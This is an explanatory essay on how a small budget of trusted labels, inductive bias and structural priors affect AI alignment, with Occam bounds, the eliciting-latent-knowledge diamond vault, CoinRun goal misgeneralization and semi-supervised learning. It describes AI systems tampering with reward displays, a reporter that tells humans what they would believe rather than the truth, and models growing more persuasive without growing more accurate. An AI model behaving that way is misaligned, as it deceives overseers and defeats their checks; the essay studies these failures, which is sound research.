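# How far a few trusted labels can go in aligning AI models

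## Sparse trusted labels and why a learner's assumptions matter

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems behave as the people responsible for them intend. For systems that learn from data, much of that effort depends on labels, which are judgements of an input or a model's output, such as that a message is a scam, an answer is wrong, or one summary is better than another. A trusted label is one accurate enough for developers to treat as correct. The label budget is the number of trusted labels a developer can afford, or their total cost. That number is nearly always tiny compared with the number of cases the model will handle, so a few thousand trusted labels may have to stand in for judgements of millions of answers that nobody will check.

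The developer wants the model to learn the intended rule, meaning the behaviour the labellers want in every case, labelled or not. The labels are examples of that rule applied to a small sample of cases. A model's behaviour on the other cases depends partly on the labels and partly on assumptions in the data, the model and the training method, often without anyone having chosen them.

### How a language model learns, and where people come in

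A large language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. It takes in text and gives a probability for each token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Training usually has three stages.

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model predicts the next token in an enormous body of text. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to make the correct tokens more likely. AISI's *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes an industrial process of simple updates, repeated for millions of steps over trillions of tokens. Nobody has to label the text, because the correct answer is always the token that comes next. The resulting model has learned a great deal about the world, including how people lie, flatter and write bad code, but it has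 no particular tendency to be helpful.

Developers then fine-tune the model to produce good responses to a set of prompts. People write or at least select these responses. Each example works as a label because it shows an acceptable answer to one prompt.

In reinforcement learning, the last stage, the model produces its own outputs and receives a score, the reward, for each complete attempt at a task (an episode). Training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A program can compute the reward when a maths problem has a known answer or a piece of code comes with tests. For most other tasks, the reward ultimately comes from human judgement. People typically compare pairs of outputs, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict those comparisons and score the outputs that nobody reads. In early work on games and simulated robots, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human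 Preferences* (Christiano et al., 2017) found that between fifteen minutes and five hours of feedback from non-experts was enough to learn most of the tasks tried. About an hour was enough for new behaviours such as a backflip. A small set of human judgements therefore already steers a very large amount of training.

People also label outputs to test a finished model and to train the automated judges that monitor it in use. All of these purposes draw on the same budget.

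### Why trusted labels run short

The most obvious reason trusted labels are sparse is that they take a long time to produce. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of an office-cleaning robot whose real objective might be how happy the user would be after a few hours of inspecting the result. At three hours per inspection, a thousand such labels would take 3,000 hours, or about a year and a half of one person's full-time work.

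Some judgements also need expertise that few people have, such as whether a code change opens a security hole or whether a proposed dose is safe. A crowd of hurried raters may all make the same mistake.

Rare events cause a different difficulty. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one episode out of 10,000. A reviewer who reads 1,700 randomly chosen episodes has roughly an 84% chance of finding no example. In that case, even if every label is correct, the labels contain nothing about the behaviour that matters most.

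For some tasks, the people who could judge the output are too expensive to hire, or no one can judge it at all. AISI names advanced science, software engineering and biotech laboratory work as areas where oversight could break down without obvious warning signs. Software can sometimes check the output instead, as when a proof checker determines whether a proof is valid. No equivalent checker exists for a research plan or a security policy, and paying more raters to guess only adds labels that can't be trusted.

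### The problem as researchers posed it in 2016

Amodei and colleagues sorted AI accidents by where the design went wrong. The designer might write down the wrong objective, or might have the right one but build a system that learns badly from its data. Sparse labels belong to a case between these, in which the designer knows the correct objective, or can at least consult someone who can evaluate it, but can do so only occasionally. The system then has to extrapolate from limited samples, and may do it badly. In their example, a cleaning robot should throw away stray candy wrappers but set aside stray phones. It could settle a doubtful case by asking the office staff whether they had lost anything, but it can't ask about every object on the floor.

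Amodei and colleagues proposed semi-supervised reinforcement learning as a framework for this, which they say drew heavily on an informal essay by Paul Christiano, one of the co-authors. The agent (the system that learns to act) sees its reward on only a small fraction of episodes or time steps, but its performance counts on all of them. The labelled episodes might be a random subset, but they were most interested in a version where the agent itself requests the reward when seeing it would be most useful.

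A simple baseline discards the unlabelled episodes and runs ordinary reinforcement learning on the rest, but it generally learns very slowly. The goal is to learn almost as quickly and robustly as if every episode had a label. Labelling only some episodes could save a lot of money. If one careful evaluation costs ten times as much as running an episode, evaluating every episode multiplies the cost of training by eleven, while evaluating one in ten only doubles it.

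The robot would rely mostly on proxies, which are easily obtained signals that predict the harder-to-obtain true reward. It might find that the answer to "is the room clean?" closely tracks a detailed human evaluation, and later that checking for visible dirt is even easier and nearly as good. It would also have to learn when each proxy is valid. Amodei and colleagues argued that this could favour transparency, because if an agent hides a mess under the rug, the user's reaction no longer predicts the true reward, and the agent loses a signal it needs.

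They made that argument without experimental results, but they suggested some experiments. One was to give the reward on a random 10% of episodes in a simple control task, such as balancing a pole on a cart, and see whether learning slowed. Another was to have an agent play Atari games, seeing the true score only a few times and otherwise relying on the on-screen score. In a harder variant, the agent could alter the display without changing the true score.

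The altered display illustrates much of the difficulty. Until the agent tampers with it, "raise the score" and "raise the number on the screen" earn identical rewards. The second is a proxy rule, a behaviour that fits the labels but departs from the intended rule elsewhere. Telling the two apart requires something besides rewards sampled before any tampering.

### Inductive bias and structural priors

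Inductive bias is whatever leads a learner to one rule over others that fit the same labels equally well. AISI notes that infinitely many functions can match a training set and differ on other inputs, and that which one is learned depends on the optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts the parameters), the network's architecture, the order of the training material, the way text is cut into tokens, and several other design decisions. Few developers make those decisions with the intended rule in mind.

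Every learner needs an inductive bias, because without one the labelled cases would imply nothing about the others. In *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, the philosophers Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) distinguish a restriction, which rules out some functions, from a preference, which ranks the rest. Restriction explains little about how neural networks generalize. Sterkenburg and colleagues recount a 2017 experiment in which Zhang and colleagues replaced the labels in a standard image dataset with random ones. Networks that classified new images well after training on the real labels could also fit the random labels almost perfectly. Networks that flexible could have fitted the real labels with a rule that fails on new images, but they usually don't. Some kind of preference must explain why, though researchers still disagree about how to describe it.

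A structural prior is an inductive bias that rests on a stated assumption about structure. Stating the assumption lets people test it. Structure can be in four places, and all four are present in the task of deciding whether a coding agent's reports about its own work are honest when an expert has checked only a few of them.

- In the data. Reports may fall into natural clusters, so that one label speaks for many similar reports. This fails if a cluster mixes honest reports with skilful imitations.
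- In pretrained representations, the internal encodings that a model built up during pretraining. The model may already encode whether a statement is true, and then a few labels need only point to that encoding. They might point instead to an encoding of what a reader would find convincing.
- In logical relations between answers. If one report says that every test passed and another says that a test failed in the same run, at least one is false, and nobody needs a label to know it. A set of answers can, however, be perfectly consistent and wrong.
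- In the network and its updates. Developers can decide which parameters an episode is allowed to change, for instance by confining what the model learns from suspicious episodes to a part that they later remove. Whether the unwanted behaviour stays in that part is an empirical question.

### What a good assumption is worth in labels

Learning theory puts a price on all this. Suppose a learner finds a rule *h* that agrees with every one of *m* trusted labels, on cases that are independent random draws from some source. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

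error(*h*) ≤ ( ln(1/*P*(*h*)) + ln(1/δ) ) / *m*

This is called an Occam bound, after the maxim that one should prefer simpler explanations. Here error(*h*) is the probability that the rule *h* is wrong on a new case from the same source, and ln is the natural logarithm. *P*(*h*) is the rule's prior probability, a weight chosen before seeing any labels; the weights of all possible rules add up to at most 1. δ is the accepted risk that the sample is so unrepresentative that the guarantee fails.

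Langford's (2005) *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification* supplies the parts of the short proof. A fixed rule with true error ε agrees with all *m* labels with probability (1 − ε)^*m*, which is at most *e*^(−ε*m*). A bad rule can therefore look perfect by luck, but the chance shrinks quickly as labels accumulate. A learner that searches through many rules has more chances to find a bad one that looks perfect. To account for that, we divide the total risk δ among the rules in proportion to their prior weights, so rule *h* gets δ*P*(*h*). Setting *e*^(−ε*m*) equal to that share and solving for ε gives the bound. The shares add up to no more than δ, so the guarantee covers every rule at once, including whichever one the learner picks after studying the labels.

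With δ = 0.05 and a target error of 1%, a rule with prior probability 2^−20, about one in a million, needs (13.86 + 3.00) / 0.01 labels, or about 1,700. A rule with prior probability 2^−200 needs about 14,200. At three hours per label, one expert would need two and a half years to produce the labels for the first rule and twenty-one years for the second. Every halving of the prior probability adds about 69 labels.

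The prior can simply give equal weight to every rule in a finite list. For this case, *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs* (2025) gives the same bound with the logarithm of the number of rules in place of ln(1/*P*(*h*)), so a weight of 2^−20 corresponds to a list of about a million rules. The prior can also come from a description language, where a rule that takes 20 bits to write down gets the weight 2^−20. It doesn't have to express anyone's beliefs about the world. McAllester (2013), in *A PAC-Bayesian Tutorial with A Dropout Bound*, calls the prior the learner's bias on rules and assumes no relationship between that bias and the situations that nature produces. The bound still holds if the prior is badly chosen, but it is useless because any rule that fits the labels will have a tiny weight.

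It takes many more labels to justify trusting a rule when it disagrees with some of them. Suppose a 2% error rate is acceptable for the earlier rule with prior probability 2^−20. If the rule matches every label, about 840 labels are enough. If it disagrees with 1% of them, one of Langford's approximations requires about 8,800. Wrong labels have much the same effect, since even the intended rule will disagree with them. This is one reason to pay for trusted labels instead of buying more cheap ones.

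Langford also proved that the bound is tight for some learning problems, so it can't be improved much in those cases without extra information about the problem. Structural priors can supply such information.

Pretraining is the most important example, because it changes which rules are short. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that anyone who has the pretrained model can rebuild the trained one from the change in the parameters alone. The description therefore has to cover only that change, and the billions of pretrained parameters add nothing to its length, provided that they don't depend on the labels in question.

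Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, took this to an extreme with guardrail models, which classify prompts and responses as safe or unsafe. They adapted an eight-billion-parameter model by training a single number in each of its 32 layers and storing each number in two bits. Besides these 64 bits, the adaptation needed 512 bits for scaling factors, one per layer. Sharing one factor across all the layers cut the total from 576 bits to 80. Under the simple formula above, a model that matched every label would then need about 6,600 labels for a 1% error guarantee instead of about 41,300, counting the few extra bits that mark where the description ends. Across five guardrail models and four benchmarks, Lamb and colleagues found that the strength of the guarantee depended more on the complexity of the adaptation than on the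 size of the underlying model.

The same idea works for prompts. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (Madras, Safyan and Zhang, 2025) used a language model's probabilities as the prior over instructions for detecting hate speech. The instruction "Is this hate speech?" had a prior probability of about 2^−25 and erred on 13.1% of the training comments and 11.2% of the test comments. A long, detailed instruction, which an automated search had tuned for accuracy alone, had a prior probability of about 2^−120. It erred on fewer training comments (8.7%) but more test comments (14.1%). This is one dataset with at most 160 training comments per instruction, so it illustrates the theory more than it confirms it. The theory's guarantees can also be loose. For the short instruction, the guarantee was only that the error was below 46.8%.

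In that experiment, the language model gave a handwritten instruction a prior probability of about 2^−57 with no context, and about 2^−39 after reading a brief description of the task. The description made the same instruction about eighteen bits simpler by this measure, which bears on an old objection to Occam arguments. Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that the simplicity of an individual rule always depends on a choice of language, and that bounds of this type are tight only when the rules that fit the data happen to be short in the chosen language. They seem right about this. Once someone has found a short rule that fits a random sample of labels, the guarantee needs no further assumption that the world is simple. That assumption is needed earlier, when hoping that such a rule exists and that training will find it.

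Whatever prior is chosen, the guarantee covers only cases that come from the same source as the labelled ones. Langford calls independent draws from that source the only unverifiable assumption in the theory. For an automated judge, Lamb and colleagues say this means that the monitored model's parameters, system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), sampling method and mix of user requests must stay the same between certification and use. If a change to any of these alters the cases the judge receives, the guarantee needs recomputing. Labels that an agent requests because they look informative are not random draws, so this simple bound does not cover the most attractive version of the 2016 proposal.

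Even where the condition holds, the bound limits how often the rule errs, but not which cases it gets wrong. If one episode in 10,000 is dangerous, a judge that approves everything has an error rate of 0.01%, which meets the 1% target even though the judge misses every dangerous episode.

Reinforcement learning makes the condition even harder to meet, because each update changes the model's outputs. Labels from the start of a run describe the behaviour of an earlier version of the model, so judging the current version requires either fresh labels or an assumption about what has stayed the same.

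## Why fitting the labels does not settle behaviour elsewhere

Labels can be missing at random. Suppose a developer could label any of a million answers, can afford to label only 2,000, and picks those at random. The unlabelled answers then resemble the labelled ones, and the Occam bound applies. More labels or a better prior would tighten the bound.

Labels can also be missing for a whole type of input, because nobody checked it or because nobody can judge it. A company might label only English conversations and then release the model in forty languages. Reviewers might label every code change they understand and skip the rest. In these cases the size of the labelled set matters much less, because even two million labelled English conversations contain no direct evidence about Finnish ones.

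The remedy depends on why the labels are missing. If they are missing at random, the developer can buy more or supplement the existing ones with unlabelled data. If people could judge the neglected cases but haven't looked at them, the developer should have some of those cases labelled, and a few labels may be enough. If people can't judge the cases, none of these remedies works.

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) calls the hardest cases "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks". These tasks have no clear criteria for success, and human judgement on them is systematically flawed. One of the paper's examples is deciding how much a set of honesty tests reveals about a new model. Training on human approval doesn't solve such tasks, because approval doesn't indicate correctness. It may even hide the problem, since it removes the errors that reviewers catch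 and leaves the ones they miss.

Bowkis and colleagues see two possible solutions. Developers could improve the judgements themselves through scalable oversight, for example by breaking a hard judgement into easier ones. Or they could train on easier tasks and rely on the model to generalize, but nobody can measure whether that worked without being able to judge the hard task. As a partial workaround, they suggest experiments on tasks that experts can judge but non-experts can't, so that the experts can check what a model learned from the non-experts.

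### Two reporters that fit the same labels

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the problem with an imaginary AI that guards a diamond in a vault. A network called the predictor takes in a camera recording and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. Some action sequences would let a thief take the diamond while the camera kept showing it in place. To predict this footage correctly, the predictor must somehow represent the tampering. The developers therefore add a second component, the reporter, which uses the predictor's internal state to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?"

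The argument that labels alone can't secure an honest reporter has four premises.

1. The developers can label only answers they are sure of, so they train the reporter on scenes that a person can understand from the video and the actions.
2. At least two possible reporters answer correctly in all of those scenes. The direct translator finds where the predictor represents the diamond and puts that into words. The human simulator works out what a person watching the video would believe, and gives that as its answer.
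3. The two reporters disagree in some unlabelled scenes, namely those in which the tampering would fool a person.
4. The labels influence training only through the reporter's error on labelled scenes, and both reporters have zero error there.

So the learner's inductive bias, not the labels, determines which reporter the developers get. They won't necessarily get the human simulator, and Christiano and colleagues found it plausible at first sight that translation is the more natural thing to learn. They wanted a method that works in the worst case, so they rejected a method as soon as they could describe one coherent situation in which it fails. Their counterexamples therefore show that these failures are possible, but not how often they would happen.

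The easiest premise to attack is that developers can label only easy scenes. One person could operate the vault while trying to fool a second person, and then label the scene, knowing what happened. A reporter that imitated the second person would get some of these labels wrong. But a reporter that imitated a more diligent human, one who checks for every trick people could think of, would fit the new labels too. It would still miss tampering that relied on physics no human understands.

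AI assistants might teach people that physics. Christiano and colleagues replied that the predictor may have acquired its knowledge with far fewer resources than anyone would need to explain it, so explanations produced with any reasonable amount of resources may not cover everything the predictor knows. Each of these improvements reduces the set of cases where the two reporters disagree, but none is guaranteed to eliminate it.

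### How many labels it takes to tell two rules apart

Suppose the intended rule and a proxy rule disagree on a share *q* of the cases from which the developer draws labels at random. A single label lands on a case where they agree with probability 1 − *q*. The chance that *n* independent labels all do so, and never separate the two rules, is

(1 − *q*)^*n*

To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one disagreement, the developer needs (1 − *q*)^*n* to be at most 0.05, which means *n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *q*). When *q* is small, ln(1 − *q*) is close to −*q*, and ln(0.05) is about −3, so the developer needs roughly 3/*q* labels.

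About 300 labels are enough to separate the rules if they disagree on 1% of cases, but it takes about 30,000 if they disagree on one case in 10,000. If *q* is zero, the formula gives 1 for every *n*, so no number of labels will separate them.

Here *q* is the share of cases on which two reporters disagree, counted only among cases that could receive a label. If they disagree on a fifth of the scenes that arise in use but on none of those in the training set, *q* is zero. Exposing one particular rival takes 3/*q* labels. A learner choosing among many rules needs more, which the Occam bound accounts for through the prior.

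Suppose now that the labels are not all correct. The developers label random scenes from real use, including difficult ones, and tampering fools the labellers in 1% of them. The human simulator is wrong exactly where a person would be, so the two reporters disagree only on these scenes. Every label that separates them is therefore wrong and favours the human simulator over the direct translator. With 300 labels, there is a 95% chance of at least one such error. With 3,000 there will be about thirty, so a larger labelling budget strengthens the case for the wrong reporter.

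If the developers label everything, the labels that distinguish the reporters favour the human simulator, but if they keep only the labels they are sure of, no distinguishing labels remain. They need a source of truth that doesn't depend on watching the video, such as the person who staged the theft or someone who later opens the vault. This helps only with scenes where such a source exists.

Something similar has already happened with real systems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which AI systems that received feedback on their answers became more persuasive to the people judging them, but no more accurate.

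### The agent that ran past the coin

The best-known demonstration of the *q* = 0 case is *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021), which trained agents on the video game CoinRun. The player starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end of the level. They called this goal misgeneralization, meaning that the agent keeps its abilities in a new setting but uses them to pursue something other than what the reward was for.

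The reward was correct in every training episode, so a shortage of labels did not cause the failure. Going right always led to the coin during training, so the rewards were consistent with both "get the coin" and "go right".

An agent that ignores the coin can still score fairly well, because it sometimes runs into the coin by accident. In a follow-up paper, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the coin in 59% of levels, only slightly more than the 56% for a baseline that just moved and jumped rightwards at random.

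In CoinRun, people could judge the right behaviour but hadn't checked the relevant cases, and a few well-chosen examples helped a lot. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in just 2% of training levels, the agent pursued it far more reliably. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for agents to learn to collect them anywhere.

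A learner may keep relying on a proxy even when the labels contain evidence against it. In another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments, an agent trained to find cheese in a maze learned to go to the top right corner, because the cheese was always there. The researchers then trained agents with the cheese placed in larger and larger regions around that corner, so that going to the corner no longer always earned the reward. The agents still relied on location until the region was quite large. The formula above gives only the odds that the labels contain a disagreement, and training may still fail to make proper use of it.

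When the rewards fit more than one goal, what an agent learns can be rather arbitrary. The CoinRun agent had a policy that chose its moves and a critic that estimated future reward. The critic gave its highest values to positions beside the end wall. But when the researchers made the wall passable, the agent ran straight through in all 114 trials where it reached the wall. The critic had learned something like "reach the wall" and the policy something like "go right", although both were trained on the same rewards.

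In a further test, an agent that had learned to reach a yellow line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, favouring colour over shape. Brown and Young (2026) found the opposite tendency in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, where shape generally mattered more than colour. They trained agents to reach objects of a given colour and shape in mazes, and then gave each agent 276 pairs of objects to choose between. Both teams used the same reinforcement learning algorithm, so the difference presumably comes from the networks, the images or the details of the tasks, and a developer could easily guess wrong about which feature an agent will favour.

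The biases are systematic, however. Brown and Young gave each object a single score per agent. In about 90% of held-out pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often. Goals from a first stage of training often persisted after a second stage with a different goal, and reversing the order of the stages could change the outcome considerably. A simple model with a few variables predicted an agent's preferences from its training history alone, even for kinds of training it had not been fitted to. These results are encouraging, but they come from agents in small mazes. AISI lists as an open question whether models acquire most of their goal-like representations during critical periods in training.

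### Whether simplicity picks out the intended rule

A learner that prefers the simplest rule that fits may not learn the intended one. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed this for the important problem of working out what people want from what they do.

"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) describes a person as a pair (*p*, *R*). The reward function *R* represents what the person wants, and the planner *p* turns those wants into behaviour, mistakes included. An observer who knows the person's behaviour π in every possible situation looks for a pair with *p*(*R*) = π. Every *R* belongs to such a pair, because there is always a planner that ignores its input and outputs π. Even complete knowledge of a person's behaviour therefore doesn't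 rule out any preferences.

Preferring simpler pairs doesn't fix the inference. Armstrong and Mindermann measured a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Since applying *p* to *R* gives π, no pair can be much simpler than π. Some absurd pairs come close to that minimum. In one, the person wants nothing and does π anyway, and in another, the person's only desire at each moment is to do whatever π prescribes. A realistic account, with particular wants and biases, probably takes a longer program.

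Suppose a planner *p* applied to a reward *R* explains an agent's behaviour. Let −*p* be the planner that does with any reward what *p* would do with its opposite. Then −*p* applied to −*R* gives exactly the same behaviour, and its description is hardly any longer, so we can't choose between the two explanations by simplicity. For example, a chess player who keeps losing may want to win and play badly, or may want to lose and be good at losing.

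Program length depends on the programming language, so someone could design a language in which the true account is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorems cover languages that can express a few basic operations briefly, which seems a fair requirement. They gave only informal arguments that realistic accounts are more complex than the absurd ones, but the mirror-image result doesn't depend on those arguments.

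They concluded that the observer needs normative assumptions, such as which wants are likely or what counts as roughly rational, and that these can't come from observation alone. A trusted label can supply one. If the player says "I wanted to win" and the developer believes it, that rules out the mirror-image explanation. But the developer has to decide to treat the statement as true rather than as more behaviour to explain.

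### A theorem about sparse rules

Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026), in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, argue that simplicity does help in many other situations. Their example is a network that learns to tell cats from dogs using photos in which the top-left pixel is always red. The rule "cat or dog" fits these photos perfectly, but so does "cat or dog, but swap the answers if the top-left pixel is yellow". Nobody expects a network to learn the second rule, but the classic theorems of learning theory don't rule it out, because they assume that new photos come from the same source as the training photos.

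Their explanation is that the plain rule depends on fewer features. Suppose each case has *n* features. A rule is *k*-sparse if it depends on at most *k* of them. Write Feat(*h*) for the features that a rule *h* depends on, let *f* be the intended rule, and assume that *f* is *k*-sparse. The theorem says that with

*m* ≥ *C* · (*d* + *k* log *n*)/ε · log(1/(δε))

random labels, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ. Every *k*-sparse rule *h* that fits all the labels has an error rate of at most ε, both on the training distribution and on any other distribution in which the features in Feat(*h*) and Feat(*f*), taken together, occur in the same combinations at the same rates. All the other features can change in any way. Here *C* is a constant, and *d* is the VC dimension, a standard measure of how flexible the rules are once the *k* features are fixed. The term *k* log *n* is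 the price of not knowing in advance which features matter, and it is cheap. Going from a thousand features to a million only doubles it.

The proof adds one step to the classic result. Whether *h* and *f* disagree on a case depends only on the features that at least one of them uses. If the joint distribution of those features stays the same, the rate of disagreement does too.

The guarantee still holds without an exact match if anything involving those features that happens at least a fraction ε of the time in use was at least *r* times as common in training as in use. It then needs roughly 1/*r* times as many labels, or a little over ten times as many when *r* = 0.1. When *r* = 0 there is no guarantee, which is the *q* = 0 problem again.

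The condition applies to the features of the learned rule as well as those of the intended one, which is why the theorem does not help with many alignment problems. In an example from Aaronson and colleagues, the intended rule outputs *x*₁, while the learned rule outputs *x*₁ when *x*₂ is 0 and the opposite of *x*₁ when *x*₂ is 1. If *x*₂ is always 0 in training and always 1 in use, the learned rule fits every training label but gets every case wrong in use.

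A strict enough preference for sparsity would exclude that rule, which uses two features where one is enough, but would still allow a proxy as sparse as the intended rule. If "at the coin" and "at the right-hand end" each count as one feature in CoinRun, the rules based on them are both 1-sparse and both fit every training level. Once the coin moves, the two features are no longer correlated as they were in training, so the theorem's guarantee doesn't apply. The same problem arises with "the diamond is there" and "the diamond appears to be there". The theorem explains why an irrelevant pixel does no harm, but it gives no basis for choosing between two equally sparse rules that have always given the same answers in training.

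It also takes the list of features as given. The philosopher Nelson Goodman illustrated this problem in 1946 with the invented word "grue", which in Aaronson and colleagues' version means green until 2030 and blue afterwards. "Emeralds are green" looks simpler than "emeralds are grue", but only to someone whose basic vocabulary contains green. Aaronson and colleagues partly address this with a version in which rules depend on a few directions in the space of inputs, regardless of the coordinates used to describe it. This version requires more labels. For the classes of rules they analyse, their bound grows in proportion to *n* instead of its logarithm.

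Aaronson and colleagues also used census data to predict whether people earned more than $50,000. They trained models on Californians, tested them on Texans, and varied how many of 711 data columns the models used. On Californians held back from training, balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two income groups) was 87.5% with about 100 columns and 87.6% with about 700. On Texans, it fell from 86.8% with about 100 columns to 77.3% with about 700, a drop that could not be seen from the Californian labels. A model with only eight columns scored 81.7% on Texans, also worse than the model with about 100. Aaronson and colleagues present this as an association and not a test of the theorem, because nobody knows which features the true rule uses.

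### When the proxy is the simpler rule

Sometimes a preference for simplicity favours the wrong rule. Langosco and colleagues expected proxies to often be easier to learn than intended goals, because they use simpler features or offer more frequent feedback. They rewarded one agent only for opening chests, each of which required a key. They trained it in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, where collecting every key was a good strategy. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect keys it did not need before opening the last chest.

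Christiano and colleagues considered the same possibility for the two reporters. The human simulator could become the simpler rule as the predictor grows more powerful. The direct translator seems simpler at first, because it only has to locate a few human concepts inside the predictor, whereas the human simulator has to contain a whole model of how a person reasons. But that model stays the same size however powerful the predictor becomes, while the translation could grow without any obvious limit if larger predictors represent the vault in terms further and further from human ones.

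They were more hopeful about penalizing computation time, because the direct translator can reuse work the predictor has already done, while the human simulator has to reason through the scene again. They couldn't find a training set that reliably gives the translator this advantage, but they couldn't rule one out.

If they are right about complexity, a preference for simple rules could work well on today's models and fail on more capable ones. Nobody can settle that by argument alone. One way to study it is to run experiments that plant salient false features in the data.

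### When a stronger shortcut helps

Chou and Hoang (2026) found in *When Data Imbalance Helps* that a proxy doesn't always become more dangerous as it fits more of the labels. They trained very small transformers, the type of network used in language models, to decide whether the sum of five whole numbers was odd or even. A possible shortcut was to check only whether the largest number was odd or even. The researchers varied how often this shortcut gave the right answer in the 16,384 training examples, then tested the networks on examples where it was always wrong. A run counted as a success if the network got every test example right at some checkpoint during training.

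| Share of training examples that the shortcut gets right | Successful runs, smallest one-layer network | Successful runs, larger two-layer network |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| 70% | 2 of 30 | 13 of 30 |
| 90% | 0 of 30 | 23 of 30 |

Chou and Hoang's explanation is shortcut saturation. When the shortcut works 90% of the time, the network learns it quickly and soon makes almost no error on the examples that fit it, so those examples have little further effect on the parameters. The other 10% still produce large errors and dominate the updates. By the end of training, their effect on the two-layer network's parameters was about 17 times as strong as the majority's, on average. That network seems to have had enough capacity to learn the true rule alongside the shortcut. In the one-layer network, the minority's effect was about nine times as strong as the majority's, but the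 network kept using the shortcut. When the shortcut works only 50% of the time, it is no better than chance, so the network never learns it properly and neither group of examples dominates.

The measurements fit this explanation, but Chou and Hoang did not intervene on the mechanism to confirm it. On one of their four tasks, the pattern across network sizes reversed, and a one-layer network did best. With a stronger penalty on large parameters, 21 of 30 runs reached a perfect score at some point, but 15 of those later fell back towards the shortcut.

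The result gives reason to doubt that balancing a training set is always the right response to a known shortcut. It doesn't solve the *q* = 0 problem, because even in the most lopsided setting about 1,600 labels contradicted the shortcut. If none had, the same mechanism would have worked against the true rule, because the shortcut would have fitted every example and left no errors to push the network away from it.

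## When unlabelled or unreliable data can stand in for labels

A developer with 2,000 trusted labels may also have millions of unjudged model outputs and many judgements from unvetted raters, both of which are cheap to collect. These data can replace some trusted labels, but only if certain assumptions about how they relate to the truth hold. An AI system or its judges could violate some of these assumptions quite easily.

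Unlabelled data shows only which inputs are common. As Sinha and Belkin explain in *The Value of Labeled and Unlabeled Examples when the Model is Imperfect*, unlabelled data comes from *p*(*x*), the distribution of inputs, but the developer wants *p*(*x*, *y*), the distribution of inputs together with their correct labels. Many different distributions *p*(*x*, *y*) share the same *p*(*x*), so semi-supervised learning, which trains on a few labelled cases and many unlabelled ones, needs some link between *p*(*x*) and *p*(*x*, *y*).

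### Two clusters and ten labels

A developer might have 100,000 reports that a coding agent wrote about its own work. A program turns each report into a point in space, with similar reports close together, and the points form two clusters of equal size. In one cluster 95% of the reports are honest and in the other 95% are false, but the developer doesn't know this yet. An expert checks five random reports from each cluster, and the developer labels each cluster with the majority verdict from its five reports.

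The majority label for a cluster is wrong only if at least three of its five labelled reports are exceptions, which has a probability of about 0.12%. With ten labels, the developer names both clusters correctly about 99.8% of the time and can then label 100,000 reports with 95% accuracy. With one label per cluster, the chance of getting at least one name wrong would be nearly 10%. Using more than ten labels would add little with this method, because the 5,000 exceptions are in the wrong cluster even when the developer names both clusters correctly.

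The Occam bound explains why so few labels are enough. Each cluster is either honest or false, so the unlabelled reports alone narrow the candidate rules to four.

Castelli and Cover proved a general version of this. They assumed that the learner knows how the inputs of each class are distributed, *p*₁ and *p*₂, but not which distribution belongs to which class, or what share η of all cases comes from the first. As Sinha and Belkin restate the result, with *u* unlabelled and *l* labelled cases, the error above the best achievable is roughly

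*O*(1/*u*) + *e*^(−*Dl*), where *D* = −ln( 2√(η(1 − η)) · ∫ √(*p*₁(*x*) *p*₂(*x*)) d*x* )

The result holds when unlabelled cases greatly outnumber labelled ones. The integral measures how much the two distributions overlap, from 0 if they never overlap to 1 if they are identical, so *D* is large when the classes are easy to tell apart.

For two equally common bell curves whose centres are Δ standard deviations apart, *D* is Δ²/8. At a distance of four, *D* is 2 and each extra label divides the second term by about 7.4, so five labels bring it down to 0.00005. If we ignore constants, it takes about 22,000 unlabelled cases to bring the first term that low. At a distance of two, *D* is only 0.5 and each label divides the second term by about 1.6. The labels don't reduce the error from the overlap itself, which is 2.3% at a distance of four and 16% at a distance of two.

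In practice, developers have to estimate the distributions. When the classes are bell curves with unknown centres in *d* dimensions, a result by Ratsaby and Venkatesh replaces the first term with one that shrinks like *d*/*u*^(1/3), so halving it takes eight times as many unlabelled cases. The term that depends on labels still shrinks exponentially as labels are added.

Sinha and Belkin studied the case where the assumed shapes are slightly wrong. The error then falls exponentially only until it is within about ε of the best achievable, where ε measures how far the true distributions depart from the model. After that it falls like 1/√*l*, where *l* is the number of labels, so halving it takes four times as many labels. Beyond a certain point, extra unlabelled data doesn't help.

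### Assumptions about clusters, surfaces and views

Most methods assume something looser than exact shapes. Under the cluster assumption, inputs in the same cluster have the same label. Rigollet's formal version keeps only the inputs whose density *p*(*x*) exceeds some level *a*. These inputs form separate regions once any thin bridges between them are removed, and all points in one region must have the same best label. If a region mixes honest reports with false ones, a learner that relies on the assumption will give them all the same label. More unlabelled data won't correct this, because it only helps the learner locate the region.

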